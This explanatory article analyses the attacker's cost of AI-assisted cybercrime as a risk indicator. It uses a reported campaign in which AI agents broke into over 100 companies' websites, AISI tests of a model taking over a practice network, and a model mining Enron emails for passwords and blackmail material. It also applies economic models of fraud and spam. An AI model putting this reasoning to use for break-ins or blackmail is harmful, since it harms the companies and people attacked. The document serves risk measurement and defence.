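# Tracking the falling cost of AI misuse as a measure of risk

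## What does it mean to track the cost of misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network, defrauding people or spreading propaganda. People did all of this long before AI existed, but they needed money, time and skill. An AI system can do some of the work, which makes the harmful act cheaper and opens it to people who could not have managed it alone. Security researchers have therefore proposed tracking what a given attack costs the attacker. If the cost drops from a team's wages to the price of a restaurant meal, more people will probably try the attack, and someone tracking the cost might be able to predict the increase.

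In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. As Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and left nearly all the work to a group of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks a next step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and repeats this until it reaches the goal or gives up. In about three weeks the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of probing.

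Developers usually charge for every token a model reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 for each successful hack.

Nobody knows what a human crew would have charged for the same campaign. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, includes an estimate of the labour in a comparable job. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a practice network of about 20 machines and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts. The practice network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so a well-guarded company would be a harder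 target.

### What counts as cost

"The cost of cybercrime" usually means what victims lose. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it in this sense when it cites an estimate in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The attacker's cost is everything the attacker must put in or risk to carry out the act, including money, time, skill and possible arrest. Either can change without the other. If victims get better at recovering, losses can stay flat while the attacker's cost falls, and a gang that switches from corner shops to hospitals can cause far greater losses at the same cost to itself.

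The $5,000 leaves out the hours the hacker spent setting up Cairn, the open-source platform that ran the agents, and whatever they had to know beforehand. It also leaves out the risk of getting caught, which was real. Fagerland could watch because the hacker had left their copy of Cairn exposed on the open web.

Cost also differs from price. The criminal market price is what a buyer pays for goods such as stolen passwords, malicious software and access to hacked networks. It depends on demand, risk and trust as well as on what the seller spent. Token prices can also differ from cost, though less so, since a developer can cut them to win customers without any change in the technology. Some attackers pay no token price, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, paying only for hardware and electricity.

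The cost per attack also depends on how many attacks the fixed costs are spread over. Writing a piece of malicious software is a fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, while using it on one more victim adds a marginal cost, which is often tiny. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter gives the example of a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000, which seems strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds in a footnote that this holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. With a fixed cost *F*, a marginal cost *m* and *n* thefts, each theft costs *F*/*n* + *m*, so over ten thefts a fixed cost of $1,000 comes to $100 per theft. For the hacker who used agents, the instructions and setup were fixed costs and the tokens were mostly a marginal cost. The developers had paid the enormous fixed cost of training the models.

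Cost per attempt is the average spending on one try. Cost per success is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes, or equivalently, cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Because most attempts fail, cost per success is the higher figure. Fagerland's hacker spent about $4 per attempt and succeeded roughly one time in twelve, so each success cost about $50. Headlines about a "$4 hack" and a "$50 hack" could both describe this campaign.

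An attacker can also raise the success rate by spending more on each attempt. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the tokens spent on an attempt added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doubling adds ten points. An attacker who goes from 5% to 15% spends twice as much per attempt but succeeds three times as often, so the cost per success falls by a third. An attacker who goes from 40% to 50% succeeds only a quarter more often, so the cost per success rises by 60%. Doubling lowers the cost per success only while the points it adds exceed the current success rate. Measuring the cost of a successful attack at a single arbitrary budget therefore tends to overstate it, because a real attacker can look for the budget that makes it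 lowest.

"Success" also has to be defined. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, left the breached companies. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a standalone site that held only product support information. So the $50 paid for a break-in, and turning a break-in into spendable money, which criminals call cashing out, is a separate job with its own costs.

Skill is the hardest part of an attacker's cost to express in dollars. One can measure it in expert hours, in the wages for those hours, or by the least skilled person who can do the job. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the 20 hours on AISI's practice network come to $2,000, but a would-be criminal with $2,000 and no skills still has to find an expert willing to commit a crime for a stranger. The wage figure therefore understates that person's cost, perhaps by a lot.

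The minimum skill needed for misuse has fallen quickly, which a chart of token prices would not show. The American research organisation RAND gave people capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a purpose-built system to find hidden text. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the harder challenges were very difficult for both novices and technically trained people, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

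Researchers call this sort of gain uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful or related task with AI than with the tools they already had. Uplift studies measure it by comparing people with and without AI. One example is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level.

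### From cost to risk

A cheap attack that nobody attempts harms no one. To get from cost to risk one needs the other quantities involved, and Murray and colleagues, several of them at the risk-research organisation SaferAI, use a decomposition with four factors:

*risk = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success*

If one counts attempts per year and harm in dollars, the product is the expected damage per year.

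A fall in cost most directly affects the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, names both effects. Capability uplift improves people's skills, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the speed and scale of attacks. In the terms used above, a lower skill cost lets more actors in, and a lower cost per attempt stretches each actor's budget. If the $4 attempt became a $2 attempt, the same $5,000 would pay for 2,400 attempts, though the hacker might not make that many.

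Making an attempt cheaper doesn't improve its chance of success unless the attacker spends the savings on a longer attempt. But a better model can improve that chance without changing the cost per attempt. The cost per success would then fall, which someone tracking only the cost per attempt would miss.

Harm per success is the factor that no cost figure measures. It depends on who the victim is, what the intruder finds and what the intruder does next. A fall from $500 to $50 per break-in looks the same whether the break-ins reach product manuals or credit card numbers. Falling costs could still raise harm per success indirectly, if attackers who save money on small targets move up to larger and better-defended ones.

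AI itself, as opposed to its price, can affect all four factors. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that, across the nine, the increase in risk came from all four factors rather than any single one. This gives some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that cost alone can stand in for risk. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

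The formula's four factors are linked in practice, so it is a mistake to double one and hold the other three constant. For example, the people a cheap tool draws in may be less skilled than those already at work, which would raise the number of actors but lower the average chance of success.

### Work factor and cost to break

Cryptographers have long measured security by the effort an attacker needs. Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines a cipher's "work characteristic" as the average amount of work, in "man hours" for instance, needed to find the key from an intercepted message of a given length. A breakable cipher can still be good enough in practice if the work stays so high that the enemy gives up, or finishes only when the information is out of date.

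Shannon also saw that such a measure has a weak point, because the work needed to break a cipher depends on the method. If a cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, an enemy who tried every possible key, at a million a second, would need trillions of years, but one who could find a series of tests that each rule out half of the remaining keys would need about 88 tests. The designer therefore has to worry about whichever method takes the least work, even if nobody has thought of it yet. Shannon remarked that many ciphers built to resist every known attack had been broken by new ones.

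By the 1970s engineers were calling this quantity the work factor and trying to apply it to whole computer systems. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advises comparing the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. Its example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Trying them all would take 53 days for someone typing a guess every ten seconds at a terminal. A computer making a million guesses a second could try them all against the same password in under half a second.

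But Saltzer and Schroeder thought that nobody could calculate a work factor for many protections, because attackers seldom try every possibility. They wait for a hardware fault or look for a programmer's mistake, and it is very hard to predict how long that search will take. AI agents have made the work factor somewhat easier to estimate. The cost of an agent's search is metered, and a tester can rerun the search from the start as often as the budget allows, which isn't possible with a human expert who remembers the answer. Ten runs with three successes give a crude estimate of the work factor.

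Before AI agents could be run to measure the cost of an attack, Schechter (2002) proposed using a market to measure it. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* defined the "cost to break" of a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Schechter worried that software buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one and so would not pay extra for security. A dollar figure would let them compare products.

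A firm can estimate a product's cost to break by offering rewards for attacks. To show that a competitor's product is weak, it offers, say, $5,000 for the first working attack. If someone delivers one, a criminal could presumably have bought the same attack for that price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To show that its own product is strong, the firm pays for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. If they stop when the reward is $20,000, apparently nobody can find another for less, so the cost to break is at least $20,000.

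A fixed reward can be far more than it costs to find a flaw, so Schechter would start the reward low and raise it over time. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply would like to wait for a higher reward, but can't wait beyond the point where the next-cheapest tester would step in. This competition keeps the reward close to the real cost.

Both bounds rest on large assumptions. The upper bound depends on people who sell to a company being willing to sell to a criminal at the same price, and many wouldn't. The lower bound depends on reports stopping because there is nothing left to find at that price, but capable people may have been busy elsewhere. The words "lowest" and "anyone" in the definition create another problem for tracking misuse. If one expert can break a system for $1,000 and AI reduces everyone else's cost from $50,000 to $2,000, the cost to break stays at $1,000 even though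 far more people could afford an attack.

Schechter compared products and treated the pool of attackers as given, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues start from typical attacks and ask how much AI lowers the cost of each stage in time, expertise, tools and infrastructure. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of the stages that once limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. One such stage is finding a previously unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months.

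### What a good indicator must do

The attacker's cost works as a warning only if it is measurable, changes before the harm occurs, and means the same thing from one year to the next.

Tokens are the easiest to measure because they are billed. Measuring the skill required takes experiments with people, which are slow. Participants in RAND's study used chatbots from August 2025, and RAND's later finding about novices using agents has already superseded the result. There is no obvious way to measure the risk of arrest.

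A leading indicator moves before the thing it is meant to predict. Fagerland's $50 figure could not warn of the campaign it describes, because he got it by watching the break-ins happen, though it might still warn of the next campaign. A test on a practice network needs no victims, so researchers can run it before a campaign begins. How much warning it gives depends on how long criminals must wait before they can use a model as good as the one tested.

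Keeping a task's meaning constant may be the hardest of these. "Breaking into an online shop" will not be the same act in 2028 as in 2026 if shops have repaired their software since. If testers keep attacking a replica of a 2026 shop, the cost will keep falling but become a worse guide to the cost of attacking real shops. AISI expects its own undefended practice networks to become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. If testers switch to an up-to-date shop every year, changes in the cost will reflect progress in both AI and defence. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem with goods that change from year to year, and Rodriguez and colleagues propose adapting their solution by using an evolving "basket" of typical attacks.

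## Why would cheaper attacks mean more attacks?

Falling costs can indicate more attacks only if attackers respond to cost. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard reason to expect that they do. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), he proposed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Likelier conviction, harsher sentences and better-paid honest work should therefore reduce crime, and making crime cheaper to commit should increase it.

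When the aim is money, a stripped-down version of the model needs only three quantities. Let *C* be the cost of an attempt, *p* the chance that it succeeds, and *V* the gain from a success. An attempt pays on average if

*p* × *V* − *C* > 0

Dividing both sides by *p* gives *V* > *C*/*p*. The break-even value, *C*/*p*, is the smallest gain from a success that makes an attack worth attempting. It equals the cost per success, so Fagerland's hacker would break even if each hacked site brought in about $50.

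That figure counts only tokens. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley uses the same condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), but says *C* must include the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. In Becker's model, *C* would also include the risk of punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an arrest that the hacker would pay $100,000 to avoid. This adds $10 to the $4 cost of each attempt, and cheaper tokens would not reduce that $10. At one success in twelve attempts, the break-even value rises from about $50 to about $170.

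Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", though people often treat the cost of committing cybercrime as too small to matter. He argues that if attacks were free, criminals would attack everybody continuously, and the amount of spam we get would seem surprisingly small.

If he is right, the argument that cheaper attacks mean more attacks has four steps, any of which could fail. First, AI lowers *C* or raises *p*, so the break-even value falls. Second, some targets are worth less than the old break-even value but more than the new one, so attackers who used to ignore them now have a reason to try. Third, those attackers have enough time, partners and ways of collecting money to attack them. Fourth, neither *V* nor *p* drops far enough in response to cancel the gain.

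### Why most people escape attack

If cost limits attacks, many poorly protected people should have gone unharmed because attacking them wasn't profitable. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why so many such people escape harm. The book version (2013) cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, along with estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year. The traditional model, in which a determined attacker finds each person's weakest point, can't explain this gap, because there were about two billion internet users at the time and far fewer attackers.

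They explain that an internet criminal picks one method and tries it on a crowd. In their model, the expected profit is the expected gain minus the cost of reaching every user. To get the expected gain, they multiply each user's chance of succumbing by the gain from that user, add up the results, and multiply the total by the chance that the bank fails to stop the fraud. Profit therefore depends on the average over the crowd. A method that fails on nearly everyone loses money, so criminals don't use it, and the few people who would have fallen for it stay safe, however careless they are.

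Their example is guessing that someone's password is the name of their dog. This would sometimes get a thief into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. With invented numbers, suppose the research costs $1 per person, one person in 1,000 has such a password, and an account yields $500. For every 1,000 people, the thief spends $1,000 to steal $500. If an AI agent can do the research for ten cents a person, the thief spends only $100 to steal the same $500, so the attack becomes profitable even though the dog owners haven't changed their behavior.

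The example works because the research takes effort for every target. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam. Florêncio and Herley remark that a spammer might reach 350 million people for $100 but couldn't reach 3.5 million for $1. An attack that needs individual attention, such as an email written for one recipient, is non-scalable, and its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. According to Herley, most types of attack are non-scalable, even though most of the attacks people see are scalable. An AI agent can greatly reduce the cost of individual attention per target, but the total cost still grows in proportion to the number of targets because each one uses tokens.

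### The price of a false lead

Fraud shows how much the cost of pursuing each target affects what criminals do. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asks why scammers who invent stolen millions and corrupt officials don't also invent a less notorious country. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries.

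Sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but each reply creates work. The scammer has to correspond with the person, sometimes by phone, and many who reply get suspicious before they pay. Each of them can take as much effort as a real victim and brings in nothing. An absurd story drives most of these people away at the start, so the few who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

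Suppose a fraction *d* of the population would end up paying, each attack costs *C*, and each payer yields a net gain *G*. Herley shows that attacking everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, the net gain from each person who pays must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack for attacks to be profitable. This is the break-even condition again, where *d* is the chance of success and *G* + *C* is the gain before costs.

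A language model that handles the correspondence lowers *C*. Herley's paper predates such models, but one of his examples illustrates the effect. In it, a scammer who is shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't can tell which is which 90% of the time. If 1% of the population would pay and a payment is worth ten times the cost of an attack, the scammer does best to pursue only 1.6% of the population, and catches 34% of the people who would pay. If the cost of an attack falls tenfold and payments stay the same, the best strategy on Herley's curve is to pursue about 19% of the population, which catches 82% of those who would pay. The number of attacks rises more than elevenfold, but the number of victims rises only 2.4-fold, because the scammer was already pursuing the most promising people.

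Cheaper attempts also protect a criminal against bad luck. Herley considers attacks that cost $20 each and succeed once in a thousand tries. A scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before one succeeds, even if the scheme would be profitable in the long run. At $2 each, the same budget buys 5,000 attempts, and the chance that they all fail is under 1%. A fall in cost could therefore attract people with small budgets even to schemes that were already profitable on average.

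### Small targets and tailored attacks

In May 2025 a group of security researchers applied this kind of economics to language models. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a toy model. An exploit is a working method of breaking in through a software flaw, and its value to a criminal is

*value = profit per exploited victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit*

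The cost of developing an exploit is fixed, so criminals prefer software with many users. An application with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an exploit costs $100,000 for the popular application and $10,000 for the obscure one. If every user becomes a victim, the attacker needs to make one cent per victim to break even on the popular application and a dollar per victim on the obscure one. If a language model can find the flaw in the obscure application for $100, the break-even amount there also falls to one cent. Carlini and colleagues expect models to make it profitable to attack this long tail of little-used and poorly defended software.

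They also expect criminals to tailor attacks to individual victims. Until now, an attacker could either put a lot of work into one valuable target, such as a bank, or use the same crude attack on millions. Ransomware is a crude attack that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It works on anyone who wants their files back. A given victim might pay most to protect a secret in their messages, but finding that secret used to require a person to read them.

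To test this, the team ran language models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were correct. Conventional scanning software found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A model also found, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with another employee, information a criminal could use for blackmail.

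The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, so using AI made this attack at least forty times more expensive. The attack still paid for itself if a password was worth more than $0.40. The payoff condition allows for this because *V* can rise faster than *C*, but someone tracking only the attacker's cost would have seen the increase as good news.

A small failure rate can make an attack unprofitable. One that brings in $110 for every $100 spent would lose money if its revenue fell by a tenth. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, because an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value, but this is true of revenue and not of profit. They also judged that models still trailed expert hackers, which looked dated within a year, after Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's practice network.

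*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people used to confine attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic automated attacks. It argues that an agent that can probe thousands of systems at almost no additional cost needs only a small success rate to make money. But even small costs add up over many failed attempts. At $4 an attempt and a success rate of one in 1,000, each success costs $4,000, which may be more than an obscure system is worth to an attacker.

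### How many more targets?

A lower break-even value makes more targets worth attacking, and how many more depends on how many targets there are at each value. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that wealth and fame follow power laws, in which a few people have a great deal and most have little. An attacker who must spend effort on each victim therefore targets those few and ignores nearly everyone else.

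Suppose, for illustration, that the number of targets worth more than *v* dollars to an attacker is proportional to *v* to the power −*a*. The larger *a* is, the faster the number of targets falls as their value rises. If the break-even value falls tenfold, the number of viable targets grows by a factor of 10 to the power *a*, which is about 3 if *a* is 0.5, 10 if *a* is 1, and 100 if *a* is 2. The same fall in cost can therefore increase one kind of crime far more than another, so *a* would need a separate estimate for each.

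If cashing out costs a fixed $450, which the attacker pays only after succeeding, an attempt is profitable on average when *p* × (*V* − 450) > *C*. The break-even value is then *C*/*p* + 450. If AI cuts *C*/*p* from $500 to $50, the break-even value falls only from $950 to $500.

| *a* | Growth in viable targets with no cash-out cost ($500 to $50) | Growth with a $450 cash-out cost ($950 to $500) |
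|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 100-fold | 3.6-fold |

Further progress in AI hacking would do little to increase the number of viable targets. Even if break-ins became free, the break-even value would fall no lower than $450, and with *a* = 1 the number of viable targets would reach only 2.1 times its original level.

A cash-out cost that is a share of the proceeds has no such effect. If a money launderer keeps half of everything, the break-even value is $1,000 before the fall and $100 after it, which is still a tenfold drop. The effect of a cash-out cost therefore depends on whether it shrinks with the size of the theft, as well as on how large it is.

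The count of viable targets also overstates the growth in what criminals could steal, because the newly viable targets are the least valuable. With *a* = 2 and no cash-out cost, the average viable target is worth twice the break-even value, so the average is $1,000 before the fall and $100 after it. There are 100 times as many viable targets, but their total value is only ten times as high.

### Cash-out, trust and labour

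The worked example assumes that anybody willing to pay $450 can cash out as often as they like, but in bank fraud they can't. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers they discover, so a thief needs money mules, people who accept the stolen money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. Many don't know they are helping a thief. According to Herley, a mule can make one or two transfers before transactions start to bounce. A thief with 1,000 stolen passwords and 20 mules can therefore carry out about 40 thefts at most, however cheap the passwords are. Mule recruitment is the bottleneck, the stage that limits how often the crime can be done. Researchers who study criminal businesses have found other, similar cash-out bottlenecks.

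AI could loosen this constraint in some crimes. A blackmailer doesn't need to get money past a bank's fraud checks, because the victim sends it deliberately. Carlini and colleagues' most important claim here is therefore about how attackers get paid rather than how they break in. Their experiment showed that a model can find compromising secrets, but not how many victims would pay to keep them quiet.

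Criminals also have to trust each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) describes a ransomware campaign that gets its phishing infrastructure from one supplier, its malicious software from another and its "customer service" for victims from a third. One unreliable supplier can ruin the campaign, so each additional one makes failure more likely. Garg and Dev suggest that gangs will use language models to bring some of this work in-house. If so, the benefit to a gang is larger than the saving in wages, because the gang also depends on fewer strangers. This is a position paper, and it offers no measurements.

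The agents in Fagerland's case removed most of the labour from the break-ins, but a person or a model still has to work out how to use access to more than 100 companies' websites. If that takes an hour per site at an assumed $100 an hour, it costs twice as much as the hacking did.

Competition can also reduce the gain. Florêncio and Herley note that the people who are easiest to attack will attract several attackers, who must share whatever there is to steal. If five thieves instead of one find an account that holds $500, each gets $100 on average. Cheap tools that bring in new criminals would thus lower *V* for all attackers, and the number of attacks could rise much faster than the amount stolen.

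### Attackers who aren't after money

Florêncio and Herley's model leaves out attackers who act from revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and those who want one particular victim. Attackers of this kind spent several hours getting into the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan said he was lucky, since they could have gone on to his bank. Herley thinks this is almost certainly wrong, because anyone who tried to make money from that access would have been disappointed. The hackers weren't trying to make money, so the difficulty of cashing out didn't affect them.

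The formula *p* × *V* − *C* still applies to such people if *V* is what the result is worth to them. An ex-employee who would pay $200 to see a company's website go down won't spend $2,000 on an attack but might spend $50. These attackers don't need mules or launderers, so they get the full benefit of the fall in cost, and cheap AI might therefore increase malicious damage more than it increases theft. But nobody can look up how much acting on a grudge is worth to someone, so it is very hard to estimate how many people fall between the old and new break-even values.

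Lower costs may not lead governments to launch many more attacks, because a lower cost changes the decision only for attackers whom the old cost was holding back. Carlini and colleagues argue that a state attempting a sophisticated attack already has all the resources it needs, so the language models of 2025 would be unlikely to help it much.

### When defenders respond

So far, only the attacker's actions have changed *p*. Defenders can also lower it by using AI to find flaws and spot intruders, which raises the break-even value. Contest models are meant to capture both sides at once by treating the outcome as a result of what each has spent.

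The simplest such result comes from Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*. If a defender blocks an attack with probability *b*, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *b*, so attacking stops paying once

*b* > 1 − cost/benefit

The payoff condition also determines what share of attempts defenders must block. If a successful attack is worth $500 and each attempt costs $50, blocking more than 90% of attempts makes the attack unprofitable. If the cost falls to $5, defenders must block more than 99%. Each further tenfold fall in cost requires another tenfold cut in the share of attempts that get through, and security staff may find each cut harder than the last.

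Bashir and colleagues then simulated a population of agents that could attack, defend, do both or do neither, and that tended to copy whoever was doing better. When any agent could meet any other, attack and defence coexisted under a broad range of conditions. When each agent dealt only with its four neighbours on a grid, defenders formed clusters that suppressed persistent attacks. The grid might describe firms whose networks connect to one another, but it's a poor description of a hacker who can try 1,200 unrelated websites. The first, more pessimistic version therefore seems closer to the campaign that Fagerland watched.

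Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that attackers use AI against defences. If a company's software is good at detecting intruders, attackers invest in evading it, and if its staff are good at sorting alarms, attackers flood them with alarms. In his model, the odds of a break-in rise with the strength of the attack and fall with the strength of the defence, and the attacker's AI affects both.

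Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 10% chance of a break-in, or odds of 1 to 9. It installs AI defences that divide the odds by five, which lowers the chance to 2.2%. If an attacker uses AI to double the strength of the attack, the odds double and the chance rises to 4.3%. If that AI also halves the benefit of the defences, so that they divide the odds by three instead of five, the chance is 6.9%. That is still below the original 10%, but the company has lost about 60% of the reduction in risk that the defences first provided.

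In Bono's model, both sides end up spending heavily if attackers can easily erode the defences. If they can't, AI-assisted attacks against a well-defended company become unprofitable and the attacker stops investing in them. Bono also argues, outside the formal model, that a well-defended company sends some of its attackers to other companies, so its own gain in safety overstates the benefit to everyone. An attacker pursuing a very large prize, such as a state targeting critical infrastructure, stays with its target and switches to simpler methods that are harder to detect.

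Researchers disagree about which side gains more from AI. Garg and Dev expect the gap between attackers and defenders to narrow because they think whichever side is behind has more to gain from the new tools, but they give no strong reason why this should hold in general. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, though they think a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. Bono says attackers have one advantage for now, which is that they can adapt to a new defence immediately, whereas defenders who find a flaw have to repair it without breaking a system that people are using.

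The defenders' response also affects which cost is worth tracking. Suppose the price of Fagerland's $4 attempt halves to $2, but better defences cut the success rate from one in 12 to one in 48. The cost per success, and with it the break-even value, then doubles from $48 to $96.

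## How do researchers measure the economics of cybercrime?

To apply the payoff condition to a real crime, researchers need to know what attackers spend, how often they succeed and how much each success earns. Criminals rarely publish these figures, a point Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) make about spammers in *Spamalytics*. Researchers have therefore infiltrated criminals' systems, bought their products, read their leaked records and asked victims how much they lost.

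### Inside a spam network

Kanich and colleagues wanted to know how many spam emails it takes to make one sale. They studied Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Storm's operators passed instructions to the infected computers through intermediaries, and the researchers ran eight of these intermediaries themselves. They altered instructions to advertise an online pharmacy, replacing the pharmacy's web address with that of a copy they had built. The copy looked real but showed an error message at the checkout and never collected payment details. The study didn't increase the amount of spam anyone received, because Storm would have sent the same emails anyway.

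Over 26 days, Storm sent about 350 million of the altered emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. The copied site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, with shopping baskets worth $2,731.88 in total. On average, it took more than 12 million emails to produce one attempted purchase of just under $100.

The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of Storm's network, and extrapolated from that share to the whole. By this estimate, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $9,500 on each day it was active, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. Joshua Corman of IBM had said that Storm's spam made millions of dollars a day, more than a hundred times the team's daily figure.

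Kanich and colleagues measured the campaign's success and revenue but not its cost. They had only anecdotal reports that spammers charged a retail price of just under $80 per million emails sent. At that price the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the customers would have paid. Spammers who advertise somebody else's pharmacy keep only about half of each sale, so they would break even only if sending cost around $4 per million, a twentieth of the retail price.

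Storm kept sending the spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay the retail price. The pharmacy emails went to the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm's own malicious software, which only the operators had a reason to send. In that case the main cost was labour, which the team guessed at two or three good programmers. If they are right, the market price overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of at least 20, and anyone relying on it would have concluded that the campaign couldn't exist.

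The revenue figure is uncertain too. With only 28 sales, the true average number of sales for a campaign of this size could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 40. Some of the 28 buyers might have backed out or had their cards declined, while satisfied customers might have bought again. The success rate also depends heavily on what the email asks for. That same spring, the Storm botnet also sent emails offering a free electronic postcard, and about one in 265,000 of these got somebody to run the software behind the link (which the researchers had replaced with a harmless program). That is nearly 50 times the pharmacy's success rate. The team strongly cautions against applying its rates to other campaigns.

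### Buying from the spammers

Many of the same researchers then studied everything that has to happen after somebody clicks on a spam link. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam. They identified 45 businesses behind the sites selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then tried to place 120 orders from these sites, of which 76 reached payment authorisation, and 49 products arrived.

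A card payment leaves a record of the bank that collects the money for the seller. The 76 payments led to 13 banks, and three of these served the businesses behind more than 95% of the spam. Most of the drug sellers used a bank in Azerbaijan or one in Latvia, and most of the sellers of herbal products and fake watches used one in St Kitts and Nevis.

The 95% is a share of spam, not of payments, because the researchers saw no payments except their own. They assumed that every site belonging to a business used the same bank, which their repeat orders largely confirmed, and they weighted each business by how much spam advertised it. The figure therefore gives too much weight to any business that sent a lot of spam but sold very little.

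The study also gives some idea of how hard each stage is to replace. A web address cost less than $1 in bulk. Control of 1,000 infected computers cost about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. An account for taking card payments was much harder to get. The researchers couldn't find anyone who would provide one in less than five days, and the providers who dealt with such sellers held back part of the takings as security. The team kept ordering for another four months and saw only one new bank. This suggests that willing banks were scarce, but nobody was forcing the sellers to move, so it doesn't show how quickly they could have replaced a bank.

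Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payment was the bottleneck and proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain kinds of card payment with the few banks involved. The sellers would then lose most of their income, however much spam they sent. Similarly, a language model that wrote and sent spam for free would save money at stages that were already cheap, but the seller would still need a bank to process payments.

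This breadth made the results less precise. The team says it learned less about specific costs than the Storm study had, and the Storm study itself relied on a guess for the cost of sending. Test purchases can, however, identify the stage whose cost matters most.

### Leaked records and workers' accounts

A gang's own records are better evidence of its costs, and they occasionally leak. In February 2022, someone published internal chats from Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, in which members discuss wages and overheads.

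Researchers can calculate the cost per success directly from records like these, because a gang pays its staff for failed attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang pays 100 staff $2,000 a month each and spends $50,000 a month on servers and software. If 25 victims pay a ransom each month, the gang's total costs of $250,000 come to $10,000 per paying victim. If AI later let the gang halve its staff and still collect 25 ransoms a month, that figure would fall to $6,000. Researchers could see the change in the payroll even if the gang never mentioned AI.

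But researchers can't count on a gang's chats leaking every year. The gangs whose records leak may also be unusual, since a large organisation has more people who might betray it and more reason to write things down. Someone like Fagerland's hacker, who worked with AI agents, has no payroll records to leak. Conti's chats predate ChatGPT, so researchers can use them as a baseline for a gang run by people but not to measure what AI changed.

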